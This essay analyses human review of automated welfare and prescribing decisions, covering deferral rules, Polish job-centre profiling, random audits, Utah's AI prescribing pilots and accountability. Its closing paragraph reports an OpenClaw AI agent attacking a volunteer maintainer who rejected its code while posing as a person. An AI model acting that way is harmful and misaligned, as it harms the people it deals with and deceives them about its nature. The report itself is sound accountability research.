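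In the model by Saketos and colleagues, a referred case joins a queue, and every case in the queue adds a cost for each period it waits. In the missed-appointment example, a mistake costs 100, a review costs 4, and the threshold for referral is 0.93. Suppose the reviewer finishes one case a day, nine are already waiting, and each day of waiting costs 1. One more referral adds nine days of waiting, so its cost rises from 4 to 13 and the threshold drops to 0.84. (The original model assumes that reviewers are always right, which would put the two thresholds at 0.96 and 0.87.) When the queue is full, the system refers no cases, however uncertain its predictions are.

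This may be sensible for a help desk. In a benefits office, claimants with identical facts would get a human decision in a quiet month and an automated one in a busy month. An agency could accept this for payments, where a mistake usually does less harm. For refusals and child removals, it should let the queue grow and make provisional payments to people waiting for money. It should also count the cases that the system kept only because of the queue, since the falling threshold will otherwise hide a shortage of staff.

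### A diet of hard cases

Deferral changes which cases people see as well as how many. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automated welfare, reports that new systems often change caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities. Suppose a caseworker decides 20 claims a day, of which 16 are ordinary and take ten minutes each, and four are hard and take 50. That is six hours' work, or an average of 18 minutes per claim. If the system takes over the ordinary claims and her manager keeps the target of 20 a day, she will have only 18 minutes for each hard claim. If she still spent 50 minutes on each, she could decide only seven a day. Seven hard claims in a row may also tire her more than the old mixture did. Zhang and colleagues leave out this effect because they count every referred case as the same amount of work.

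A reviewer may also lose her sense of what an ordinary case looks like. Suppose 2% of all claimants give a false address, but 20% of those whose claims reach a reviewer do. Because she sees a false address in about one file in five, she may be too suspicious of a claimant whose case came to her only because his daughter was born abroad. Or she may see so much severe hardship that moderate hardship no longer seems worth acting on.

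The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues offers some direct evidence that the mix of cases matters, since people who saw mostly one kind of image made more mistakes on that kind. But the participants were judging images, not people who could explain their circumstances, and they were not professionals whose outlook had formed over years. The experiment supports the general worry about unbalanced caseloads but doesn't show which way a caseworker's judgment would drift.

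The effect on skill is harder to establish. The Allegheny hotline workers who noticed faulty scores had learned the job before the tool arrived, and at another hotline the less experienced staff followed the scores more closely. Both findings fit the idea that people learn to spot exceptions by first deciding many ordinary cases, but they also fit simpler explanations, such as new staff in any office being more cautious about disagreeing.

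The random sample in the combined rule for child benefit consists mostly of ordinary claims. As a simple precaution, the agency could mix these claims into the queue without marking them, so that every reviewer keeps seeing ordinary cases. New staff could also spend their first months deciding ordinary claims without a recommendation. To test whether a mixed caseload helps, the agency could give one to half its reviewers and only referred cases to the other half, then ask both groups to decide the same 50 files after six months.

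### How Poland turned a law into a score

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers, the computer proposed a profile, and the counsellor could change it. This was an advice system, but the counsellors were in much the same position as reviewers who see a recommendation.

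*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reconstructs how officials designed it. The statute required help to be "appropriate" to each person's needs. A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors to consider, such as someone's reasons for registering and readiness to adapt to the labour market, but did not weight them. Bovens and Zouridis had singled out this kind of law as hard to program.

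The ministry programmed it anyway, as a questionnaire with 24 questions. The computer answered eight of them from existing records, and the counsellor answered the other 16 by ticking options on a list. Each answer, or combination of answers, earned between 0 and 8 points. The software added the points under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter it, multiplied the sums by coefficients, and compared the result with fixed cutoffs.

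Ministry officials and staff from eight job centres had settled the questions and the first scores by discussion. The officials also decided how many people would qualify for most programmes before they had measured anyone's needs. A statistician adjusted the formula so that 60% of unemployed people would fall into profile II, which gave access to the widest range of programmes, and 20% into each of the other two. The ministry later changed the targets to 70% and 15% without telling parliament or the public.

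They did this largely because money was short. Before the reform, about 90% of unemployed people belonged to some priority group, yet fewer than 13% received a place on any programme in 2011. The first version of the algorithm was ready in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the law it was supposed to apply. One participant recalled that they "did some things a bit in the dark". Senior officials kept most of the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis had expected to pass to system designers, and the statistician had only a narrow task.

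The questionnaire asked what people would do to improve their chances of work, and the formula counted willingness to work without a contract as a good sign, even though the Labour Code requires a written contract. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the data were unreliable and that the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis.

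The result mattered a great deal because people in profile III had no right to the regular programmes, the special ones meant for them hardly existed, and they could not appeal against their profile. According to the research institute HIIG, 33% of unemployed people were in profile III, 65% in profile II and only 2% in profile I, far from the proportions officials had planned.

### Why Polish counsellors seldom changed the result

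Counsellors therefore had strong reasons to correct a wrong profile. But *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) cites ministry figures showing that counsellors changed just 0.58% of profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur cite a later count that was still below 4%. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how to do it and were willing to.

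Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on human oversight has concentrated on people's mental tendency to rely on machines and neglected their circumstances. Her study of the Polish system identifies four kinds of influence: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The earlier fieldwork provides examples of each.

| Kind of influence | What the Polish counsellors faced |
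|---|---|
| Policy | No legal criteria for who belonged in which profile, and a ministry that could inspect every change |
| Organisation | An average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor, interviews of about five minutes, and bonuses for offices that got more people into work |
| Professionalism | Doubt about whether the decision was theirs to make, and a belief that most people in profile III did not want a job |
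| Technology | A secret formula, a written justification for every change, and an on-screen reminder that the system recorded it |

In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. A year later, most interviews took four minutes or less. Counsellors who disagreed with the computer had to type an explanation while the next person waited, and perhaps defend it to the ministry afterwards, while agreeing took no further effort. They also had little to base an explanation on, since the law did not define the right profile and the ministry kept the formula secret until a court ordered its release in 2016.

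Accepting the formula's result was also convenient. One counsellor said that not having to look after people in profile III was a big advantage because it left her time for those she could help. Some people in that group met a counsellor only twice a year. A counsellor who believed that these people had registered only for free health insurance had little reason to question the formula that put them there.

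The 0.58% figure also excludes disagreement that never appeared as an override. The 22 listed reasons for difficulty finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought a homeless person lacked only an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, likewise conclude that counsellors worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. The ministry had made open disagreement burdensome, which encouraged counsellors to put their judgment into the data, where nobody could review it.

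The Polish research cannot show which influence mattered most, because every office had the same law and software. Sweden offers a suggestive comparison, since caseworkers there had to record a reason only for certain overrides and went against 13.5% of recommendations. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and the Swedish overrides lowered employment on average, so a higher override rate is not a sensible goal in itself. The agency should instead try to make agreeing and disagreeing equally easy, so that the reviewer's choice depends on the case.

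### Minutes per case

*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines on data protection law that require human involvement to be more than "a token gesture". It notes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes that involvement meaningful. The agency has to decide this in practice, starting with how many minutes of reviewers' time it will pay for.

The combined rule for child benefit refers 1,600 of 10,000 claims. If a proper review takes half an hour, reviewing them all takes 800 hours. An agency that has budgeted 200 hours can give each claim only seven and a half minutes. It should either hire more reviewers or refer only the 400 claims it has time to review properly.

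Short reviews can also cost more overall than long ones, because hurried reviewers make more mistakes. Suppose a five-minute review costs 1 and has a 20% error rate, while a half-hour review costs 6 and has a 3% error rate. If a mistake costs 100, the expected total cost is 1 + 0.20 × 100 = 21 for the short review and 6 + 0.03 × 100 = 9 for the long one. An agency can estimate its own error rates by giving reviewers the same old files with different time limits.

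The time should be an average, not a cap. In Douglas County, some reports took one minute and others took 40. A reviewer who must stop at the average will cut short the cases that made referral worthwhile.

### Whether to show the system's view first

A recommendation can mislead even experts. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. This is a reason to let reviewers reach their own view before they see the system's.

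But a reviewer who has made up her mind may dismiss a score she sees afterwards. The Douglas County teams in the study by Eiermann and colleagues usually explained away a score that contradicted them. Hiding everything would also be a mistake, since the Colorado teams in Grimon and Mills's experiment seem to have made good use of a score as a summary of the family's history.

The best compromise is probably to show the reviewer the facts before the system's decision. She sees the whole file from the start, along with the reason for the referral in neutral terms, such as "the mother and the register give different addresses". After she writes down a provisional decision, the screen shows what the system would have done and why, and if the two differ, she looks again at the point of disagreement. She could skip this last step for claims that the system referred because its prediction was uncertain,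 since caseworkers tend to ignore a middling score anyway.

Having reviewers record a decision before they see the system's recommendation adds perhaps a minute per case, and it gives the agency a record of their independent judgment. If reviewers who change their decisions after seeing the recommendation are usually correcting mistakes, the agency should keep showing it. If they are mostly abandoning good decisions, the agency should stop.

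### Access to the person concerned

A reviewer who reads only what the system read will often repeat its mistakes, as in the example of the carers whose sick relatives appear in no database. She needs a telephone number, an interpreter if necessary, and the power to pause a deadline while she waits for an answer. She also needs somewhere private to talk. Polish counsellors often interviewed people in shared offices, where a person might well have kept quiet about an illness or a criminal record.

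The claimant has to know what the conversation is for. The ministry advised Polish counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its list of possible answers because it feared people would cheat. One man did not realise that his counsellor was profiling him and never learned the result. Such secrecy makes some false answers less likely, but it also prevents honest people from correcting a misunderstanding. There is little to gain from hiding the reason for asking where a child sleeps.

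Finally, the reviewer needs somewhere to record what she learns. If she learns that someone is homeless and the form has no option for homelessness, she will have to tick one that is wrong. A free-text field next to every list would let her record the actual reason, and reasons that recur there should become options on the list.

### Reasons for agreeing and disagreeing

In Poland, counsellors had to justify their decision only if they changed the result. Such a rule might help if most people's overrides make decisions worse, as they did among the bail judges and the Swedish caseworkers, because a small obstacle could discourage careless ones. In the budget model, if each override used more of her budget, the caseworker would give up her least valuable overrides first.

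That argument works only if she can tell which of her overrides are valuable, and the weaker bail judges could not. An obstacle may instead discourage busy or timid reviewers but not those who are confidently wrong. If an agency finds that a certain type of override does harm, it should limit only that type.

It would be fairer to ask for a sentence or two on every referred case, whichever way the reviewer decides. She might write, "The boy sleeps at his grandmother's from Monday to Friday, and his mother pays for his food." Any extra requirement should depend on the harm the decision could do. A refusal might need a fuller explanation than a payment, even when the system recommended it. At a minute per case, writing reasons for all 1,600 child benefit referrals would take about 27 hours, a modest addition to the 800 hours.

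### Protection for reviewers who disagree

The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. A reviewer who approves a bad recommendation can blame the system, but she has no such excuse if she rejects a good one. In Poland, the reminder that the system recorded every change must have strengthened that fear.

An agency needs those records to learn from overrides. It can limit the damage by keeping them out of individual appraisals and setting no target for how often reviewers agree. When senior staff review past decisions, they should sample equal numbers of agreements and disagreements, and judge each by what the reviewer could have known at the time. This would make an unthinking approval as likely to attract attention as an override.

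Bonuses need the same care. The Polish reform rewarded job centres with high placement rates, and one manager told staff to pick people they were certain would complete a course. Reviewers have a reason to approve if their office earns money for speed, and to refuse if it earns money for savings.

Protection does little good if the reviewer's decision has no effect. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A benefits reviewer should be able to make a binding decision on the claim in front of her. She also needs a way to report faults that affect other claims, and someone with power over the system should have to reply.

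### Testing whether reviewers really judge

Green (2022) argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. For a deferral system, a trial with old claims could supply much of that evidence. The agency would choose 80 claims whose right answers it has since established, attach a correct recommendation to 40 and a wrong one to the other 40, and mix them into the reviewers' normal work. Reviewers should know that such tests take place but not which claims are part of them, and no real payment should depend on the results.

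A reviewer who corrects 30 of the 40 wrong recommendations and overturns only two of the 40 correct ones is clearly exercising judgment, while one who overturns 15 of each is disagreeing at random. If nearly everyone approves nearly all 80, the agency should first look at how much time reviewers have, what their screen shows and the rules on justification, since the same people might do much better under other conditions. Until they do, the agency should follow the EDPS's advice for cases where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

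## Checking the cases that never reached a person

Test claims can show only whether reviewers use judgment on the cases they receive. Someone also has to examine the claims that the deferral rule left to the system, to find cases like that of the mother who gave her own address because she thought the form required the official one, and whose claim the system then paid.

### Why override rates and appeals mislead

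Suppose an agency handles 100,000 child benefit claims a year. The system decides 90,000 of them and refers the other 10,000 to reviewers. If reviewers override 1% of the system's proposals, the system may be very good, or they may be approving nearly everything, as Polish counsellors did when disagreeing took them extra time. If they override 20%, they may be correcting real mistakes or acting on a prejudice. The override rate covers only the 10,000 referred claims, so it would be the same even if the system had decided the other 90,000 wrongly.

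People appeal automated decisions only when they know that something is wrong and feel able to complain. The mother will not appeal against a payment. Other claimants may not know that a computer decided their case. Australia's information commissioner searched the websites of 23 federal agencies in October 2025, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Only a minority of the agencies that may automate decisions disclosed that they do, according to iTnews' *OAIC calls on federal agencies to be transparent on ADM use*.

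### An audit of automated cases

A better check is to draw automated cases at random and have people decide them afresh. For child benefit, the audit could work like this:

1. List every claim that the system decided alone in the past three months, including those it paid, and let a computer draw 300 at random. Staff would tend to pick claims that look odd, and the mother's doesn't.
2. Remove the system's decision from each file, along with payment records that would give it away. Mix in some referred claims, so that reviewers can't assume the system found every file easy.
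3. Have an interviewer phone each claimant to ask where the child was sleeping at the time of the claim, who looked after him, and whether the form left anything out. The interviewer passes on the answers but not any remark about whether the money arrived. If the law allows, the agency should promise not to reclaim money it paid because of an honest mistake, or few people will speak freely.
4. Give each file to two reviewers, who work separately. Each decides the claim and notes whether she only had to apply the rule to the original data or had to use judgment.
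5. Compare their decisions with the system's and classify the differences. A mistyped address or a wrongly programmed law is an ordinary error. The rest should fit one of the five kinds of judgment, unless a reviewer has made a mistake.
6. Correct the wrong decisions and search for similar claims outside the sample.

The note in step 4 matters because the system can decide a missed case correctly. Reviewers might agree with the system that the boy still belongs to his mother's household, but only after weighing the grandmother's part in his life, which the system never considered. The audit should therefore count wrong decisions and missed cases separately.

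The selective labels problem is less serious here than in studies of bail or job programmes, because the agency can still find out where the boy was sleeping, whatever it decided.

### What 300 correct decisions prove

Suppose the reviewers find no errors in the 300 claims. If a share p of all automated decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

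(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

So even if the reviewers find no errors, the error rate could still be about 1%, or some 900 wrong decisions among the 90,000. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 files without an error. With two reviewers each spending half an hour per file, that is 3,000 hours of work instead of 300.

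The calculation also assumes that the interviewer reaches everyone and the reviewers overlook nothing. If 60 of the 300 claimants never answer, only 240 files remain and the bound rises to 1.2%, or about 1,100 claims. The true figure could be higher, since people who are hard to reach may have the most complicated lives. The agency should try letters and home visits before it replaces people who don't answer with claimants who do.

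### Small groups and rare decisions

Suppose 1,800 of the 90,000 automated claims come from families in temporary accommodation, and the system gets a fifth of these claims wrong and all the rest right. A random sample of 300 claims would contain about six from these families, and would have a 30% chance of including none of the 360 errors.

A separate sample of 60 claims from this group should contain about 12 errors. When the agency combines the two samples, it has to weight each group by its true size. If it divided 12 errors by 360 files, it would estimate 3,000 wrong decisions instead of 360.

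Utah has made a similar correction to a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system originally qualified for lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications has to reach 250 separately. Under the old rule, a group with only five prescriptions could have qualified if the other 245 came from other groups.

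Rare types of decision also need their own samples, as an Australian case shows. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025) investigated whether a computer system had lawfully cancelled jobseekers' income support. This was a legal investigation rather than a random audit. Officials had told the Ombudsman's office about possibly unlawful cancellations, and the country's main welfare council had raised concerns.

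The system cancelled payments without anyone considering the jobseeker's circumstances, even after Parliament changed the law in 2022. Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits* reports that this affected 1,009 people, in a system that covers about 740,000. The head of the department paused cancellations in July 2024, but the system automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments after that. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that the department's own quality checks missed the problem. The department is now reviewing each affected case and paying compensation.

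On those figures, a random sample of 300 jobseekers would have had only about a one-in-three chance of including anyone affected. A small sample of automated cancellations would probably have exposed the fault quickly, provided the reviewers knew the current law. Checking a system against its specification isn't enough, because the specification may be out of date.

Random samples have already proved useful in Britain, where a machine-learning model flags possible fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the benefits department compared the model with a randomly selected control group and found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk. But an analysis the department published in July 2025 showed that the model sent too many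 older claimants and foreign nationals for review, and people under review were more likely to have to find additional evidence. A control group like this can show how much fraud a model overlooks. To find missed cases as well, the department would have to check whether the rules had failed anyone in the control group.

### When two competent reviewers disagree

If the two reviewers in step 4 reach different decisions, they should first compare the facts each relied on, because one may have overlooked something. If they still disagree, a third reviewer can check whether either has misread the law.

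If the disagreement is about values, a majority vote would only hide it. The agency should record the claim as contested and leave it out of the count of wrong decisions. It should still count the claim as a missed case, because deciding it required a choice that the system had no authority to make. The agency should then refer the question to whoever sets policy.

The agency also needs to know how often reviewers disagree with each other before it can interpret how often they disagree with the system. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's recommendations as often as they agreed with one another. That is encouraging, but the disagreements can still fall on different cases when the rates are equal. Suppose two reviewers disagree with each other on 10 claims in 100, and each also disagrees with the system on 10. Their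 disagreements with each other may involve all kinds of families, while their disagreements with the system may all be about claims it refused from families in temporary accommodation.

### Reviewers whose judgment drifts

The audit compares the system with reviewers, so its results can change when the reviewers do, even if the system stays the same. Mou and colleagues, who built a deferral system that adapts to changes in an expert's accuracy, found that accuracy drifted even among people labelling simple photographs. Nine people who had passed the attention checks were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their sessions than in the first. Passing a test once therefore doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will stay reliable.

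A benefits office seldom gets quick feedback on whether a reviewer was right, but this may not matter much. In the photograph experiments, withholding all feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points, as long as the simulated expert's performance rose and fell as it had in the training data. So an office that had once measured how its reviewers' accuracy changes over the day could allow for that pattern afterwards. Feedback helped more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

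Feedback is also limited because the system can observe a reviewer's accuracy only on the cases it refers to her. If it stops referring cases because she seems unreliable, it can't find out whether she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring to her occasionally just to gather this information.

Those studies covered drift over a session or a working week, but reviewers in a benefits office may also change over months. A newspaper story about fraud could make a whole team stricter, just as a violent crime by a released defendant made some bail judges more likely to detain people. To detect this, the agency can put the same 60 old claims into every audit, with the names changed. Suppose reviewers approve 45 of them in spring and 36 in autumn, while their disagreements with the system double. Since the old claims are the same, at least some of the increase in disagreement probably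 comes from the reviewers.

### What Utah's stages can and cannot detect

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, a physician reviews a weekly sample.

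The state's FAQ gives different intervals, with weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions in the third. It also says two physicians must independently approve each prescription at first. The company can apply to move to the next stage only if physicians agree with the system at least 95% of the time and it has missed no "hard stops", such as a patient's pregnancy. A severe adverse event returns the system to full review.

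These stages should catch frequent mistakes before many patients suffer from them. If the system chose the wrong treatment for one patient in ten, the first physicians would soon notice. Rare mistakes are harder to catch. With no serious errors among 100 patients, the upper bound on the serious error rate is still 3%, and with none among 500 it is 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would more likely than not fail to appear among 500. The agreement rate is also imprecise, since 95 agreements in 100 are consistent with a true rate between about 89% and 98%.

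Physicians can also miss a mistake if the system never asked the patient about something important. When the system wrongly turns a patient away, there is no prescription to review, although the company must report how often hard stops occur. Outside auditors may not be able to catch these errors either. Utah's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires the individual records they receive for validation to be de-identified, so they could not phone a patient.

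Doctronic's early results are the kind of information an agency loses when full review ends. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal for 72% of requests in the first five months and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the other 9%. They thought 31% of the escalations were overcautious.

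For every 1,000 requests, that makes about 65 renewals that needed another look and 87 needless escalations. In the next phase, the system may send renewals straight to a pharmacist. Physicians would still see all 87 needless escalations, but they would see few of the 65 renewals unless a pharmacist or patient raised a concern. A manager who relied on the physicians' reports would conclude that the system's main fault was too much caution, and might loosen the rule that was protecting patients.

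Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the figures come from Doctronic's own physicians and a small sample. The state has started an independent review. In an earlier update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state said the reported disagreements carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk.

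A benefits agency could sensibly copy the stages, but it should restart the count after any major update, because results from patients treated by an old version are weak evidence about a new one. It should also keep auditing a random sample of cases after the last stage, with reviewers who can contact claimants.

### Turning findings into better rules

What the agency should change depends on the kind of judgment that the system missed. An audit of child benefit might lead to changes like these:

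| What the auditors find | Kind of judgment | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The system trusted the register over a conflicting school record | Weighing recorded facts | Refer claims with that conflict |
| Nobody asked where the child sleeps | Knowing an unrecorded fact | Ask every claimant |
| A mother speaks openly only when her partner is out of the room | Learning something from a meeting | Offer private interviews |
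| Parents share care equally, and reviewers disagree about who should get the money | Choosing between values | Ask policymakers to decide, and refer such claims until they do |
| A child has spent months in hospital, so the rule no longer counts him as living at home | Judging that a rule should not apply | Change the rule, or let reviewers depart from it |

Sometimes the best change is to take a type of decision away from the system, as Utah did when it removed two drugs from Doctronic's list.

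Each correction can create a new problem, however. Suppose reviewers approve the claim for the boy at his grandmother's because he comes home every weekend and his mother pays for his food. The agency turns this into a rule that a child belongs to the household if he spends at least two nights a week there. A year later, a nurse on night shifts claims for a daughter who sleeps at home once a week. The system proposes refusing the claim, and the reviewer now checks how many nights the daughter sleeps at home instead of asking who is bringing her up, as the reviewer would have done before the rule.

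Retraining a model can have the same effect less visibly. If the agency trains the model on reviewers' decisions about such families, the model may learn to predict those decisions confidently and stop referring the claims. Reviewers then have no chance to notice when these families' circumstances change. Exceptions also accumulate and can become as hard to trace as the old Dutch decision rules.

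The agency can reduce this risk by adding a question or a reason for referral, where possible, instead of another automatic answer. When it programs an exception, it should record the reason and set an end date. Utah's pilots, for example, last at most 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions, and the state uses them to learn whether and how to change the underlying rule. Before an exception expires, auditors should examine claims on both sides of its boundary. For the two-night rule, that would include phoning parents whose children spend only one night a week at home.

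## Assigning accountability for automated and referred cases

If an audit shows that an agency refused a claim it should have paid, someone has to explain the refusal. It can be hard to say who should do so if no person ever saw the claim.

### What accountability consists of

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his conduct to a forum. The forum can question him and judge his conduct, and he may face consequences. To establish whether anyone is accountable for a refusal, an auditor therefore has to ask who must answer, to whom, for what, and what consequences that person could face.

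An official who refuses a mother's child benefit is accountable to a tribunal if it can question the official and overturn the refusal. If the agency only publishes its decision rules on a website, it is being transparent but not accountable, because nobody has to answer questions about her claim. The consequences need not be punishments, and they can come from someone other than the body that questions the official. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot force an agency to change anything, but parliament can act on the ombudsman's report.

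Officials often have to answer to several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court asks whether a refusal was lawful, while an audit office may ask whether the agency works efficiently. A reviewer who phones every claimant may satisfy the court but build up a backlog that she has to explain to the auditors.

Accountability differs from blame, which is a judgement that someone acted wrongly. A reviewer who did everything right may still have to explain a refusal to a tribunal. Accountability also differs from legal liability, a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, which can exist even when nobody knows who caused the harm. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites British cases about workers who developed a deadly disease after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could show which employer's fibres had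 caused it, so the courts divided liability by each employer's share of the exposure.

### Counting errors before and after automation

Suppose 50 caseworkers together decide 10,000 claims a year and get 4% wrong. The agency then brings in a system that decides 9,000 of the claims and gets 2% wrong. It refers the other 1,000 to five reviewers, who get 15% wrong.

| Who decides | Decisions | Error rate | Errors | Errors per person |
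|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 caseworkers, before | 10,000 | 4% | 400 | 8 |
| System, after | 9,000 | 2% | 180 | No individual decision-maker |
| Five reviewers, after | 1,000 | 15% | 150 | 30 |

Total errors fall from 400 to 330, so claimants as a group are better off. But 30 errors are now attributed to each reviewer, compared with eight to each caseworker before, and 180 people have a wrong decision that they cannot attribute to any person.

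The reviewers may be just as good as the caseworkers were. Suppose the caseworkers also got 15% of the difficult claims wrong, the kind the system now refers. They would have made 150 of their 400 errors on those 1,000 claims and the other 250 on the remaining 9,000, an error rate of 2.8%. Each caseworker decided 200 claims a year, 20 of them difficult, and would have made three errors on those and five on the rest. A reviewer also decides 200 claims a year, but all of them are difficult, so at the same 15% rate she makes 30 errors. A manager who compared her 30 errors with a caseworker's eight would wrongly conclude that she was almost four times as bad.

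A designer's misreading of one clause of the law might cause 100 of the system's 180 errors. Once the agency finds the mistake, it can correct all 100 together, but the designer may have left years earlier.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson analysed this as the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). One wrong automated refusal may involve a legislature that wrote a vague law, a lawyer who interpreted it, a programmer who coded the interpretation, and a manager who chose which claims to refer. Bovens writes that an organisation's conduct often results from traditions and decisions that cannot be traced to any particular person.

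Bovens describes four ways a forum can respond. It can hold the organisation to account, which suits compensation because the claimant doesn't have to find out who made the mistake. It can question the person at the top, who then questions subordinates. It can hold any member responsible for what the whole organisation did, which is rarely fair outside small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which Bovens considers the most morally adequate approach, though the forum must then establish what each person did.

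Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, defends individual responsibility against some common excuses. On his account, a person is responsible for an outcome if their action or omission helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. A programmer is not excused because someone else would have written the same code, since everyone who might have written it could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible. A manager who never heard of a particular wrong refusal is not excused if mistakes of that kind were foreseeable, as they are when an agency gives five reviewers 1,000 difficult claims and too few hours.

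Even so, Thompson thinks an organisation can do more harm than its members' individual faults can explain. He therefore proposes prospective design responsibility, in which the organisation responds to a failure by naming particular people to monitor its structure and make or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, everyone will know whom to blame next time. The people named need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because people tend to learn about an organisation's weak points from friends who work there.

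Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system.

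Chiodo and colleagues describe a possible example, a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, but it had no category for jaywalkers and misclassified the pedestrian for the next 4.1 seconds. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. Criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, an Uber employee. The driver bore some blame, having allegedly been watching a phone, but Uber had a poor safety culture and expected the driver to stay alert for long periods with nothing to do.

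A benefits reviewer has more than 0.2 seconds, but she is in a similar position if her manager allows her only a few minutes to catch the faults of a system she cannot inspect.

### Whether referral concentrates or dilutes accountability

Referral seems to improve accountability because it puts a name to each difficult decision:

1. Nobody can answer for a decision unless it is clear who made it.
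2. Referral gives each difficult claim to one reviewer, who has the authority to decide it.
3. She can explain her reasons, and a tribunal can question her.
4. Therefore, referral concentrates accountability for difficult claims in an identifiable person.

This argument applies only to claims that the rule refers to a reviewer, which account for 150 of the 330 errors in the example. A named caseworker was accountable for each of the 400 earlier errors, so naming a reviewer is an improvement only over automating everything. The third premise also fails if the reviewer just approved what the system proposed, because then she has no reasons of her own to give.

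A critic might accept that referral attaches a named reviewer to a case but argue that it concentrates blame on her without making her accountable in any useful sense. By Thompson's criteria, people are not responsible for what they could not have known or done differently. Reviewers often lack the time to find out the facts, and they choose neither the deferral rule nor their caseload. But because the reviewer's name is on the file, the forum finds her first when a refusal turns out to be wrong, and it may stop asking questions once it has somebody to blame.

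How convincing that is depends on the reviewer's working conditions. It fits the Polish job centres, where counsellors had about five minutes for each interview, but is much weaker for an office where the reviewer has half an hour, a telephone and the power to make a binding decision.

Others fear that referral dilutes accountability:

1. A wrong refusal usually has several causes, such as an unclear rule, a system that applies it, and a reviewer who lets the result stand.
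2. Each person involved can truthfully point to another. The designer had left the last word to a person, the reviewer relied on the system, and the manager followed the procedure for both.
3. A forum that cannot find one person at fault will drop the matter.
4. Therefore, nobody answers for the refusal.

Goldsmith and Yang (2025) similarly argue in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an institution and risks fragmenting responsibility. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) studied 15 papers and interviewed 27 AI professionals for *No One to Blame*. They conclude that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, until the arrangements change. They add that some organisations benefit from such arrangements and keep them on purpose.

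Nguyen and colleagues turned their findings into 20 diagnostic questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. They found 17 of the 20 conditions that undermine accountability. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent presented itself as a person, and nobody could identify who was running it.

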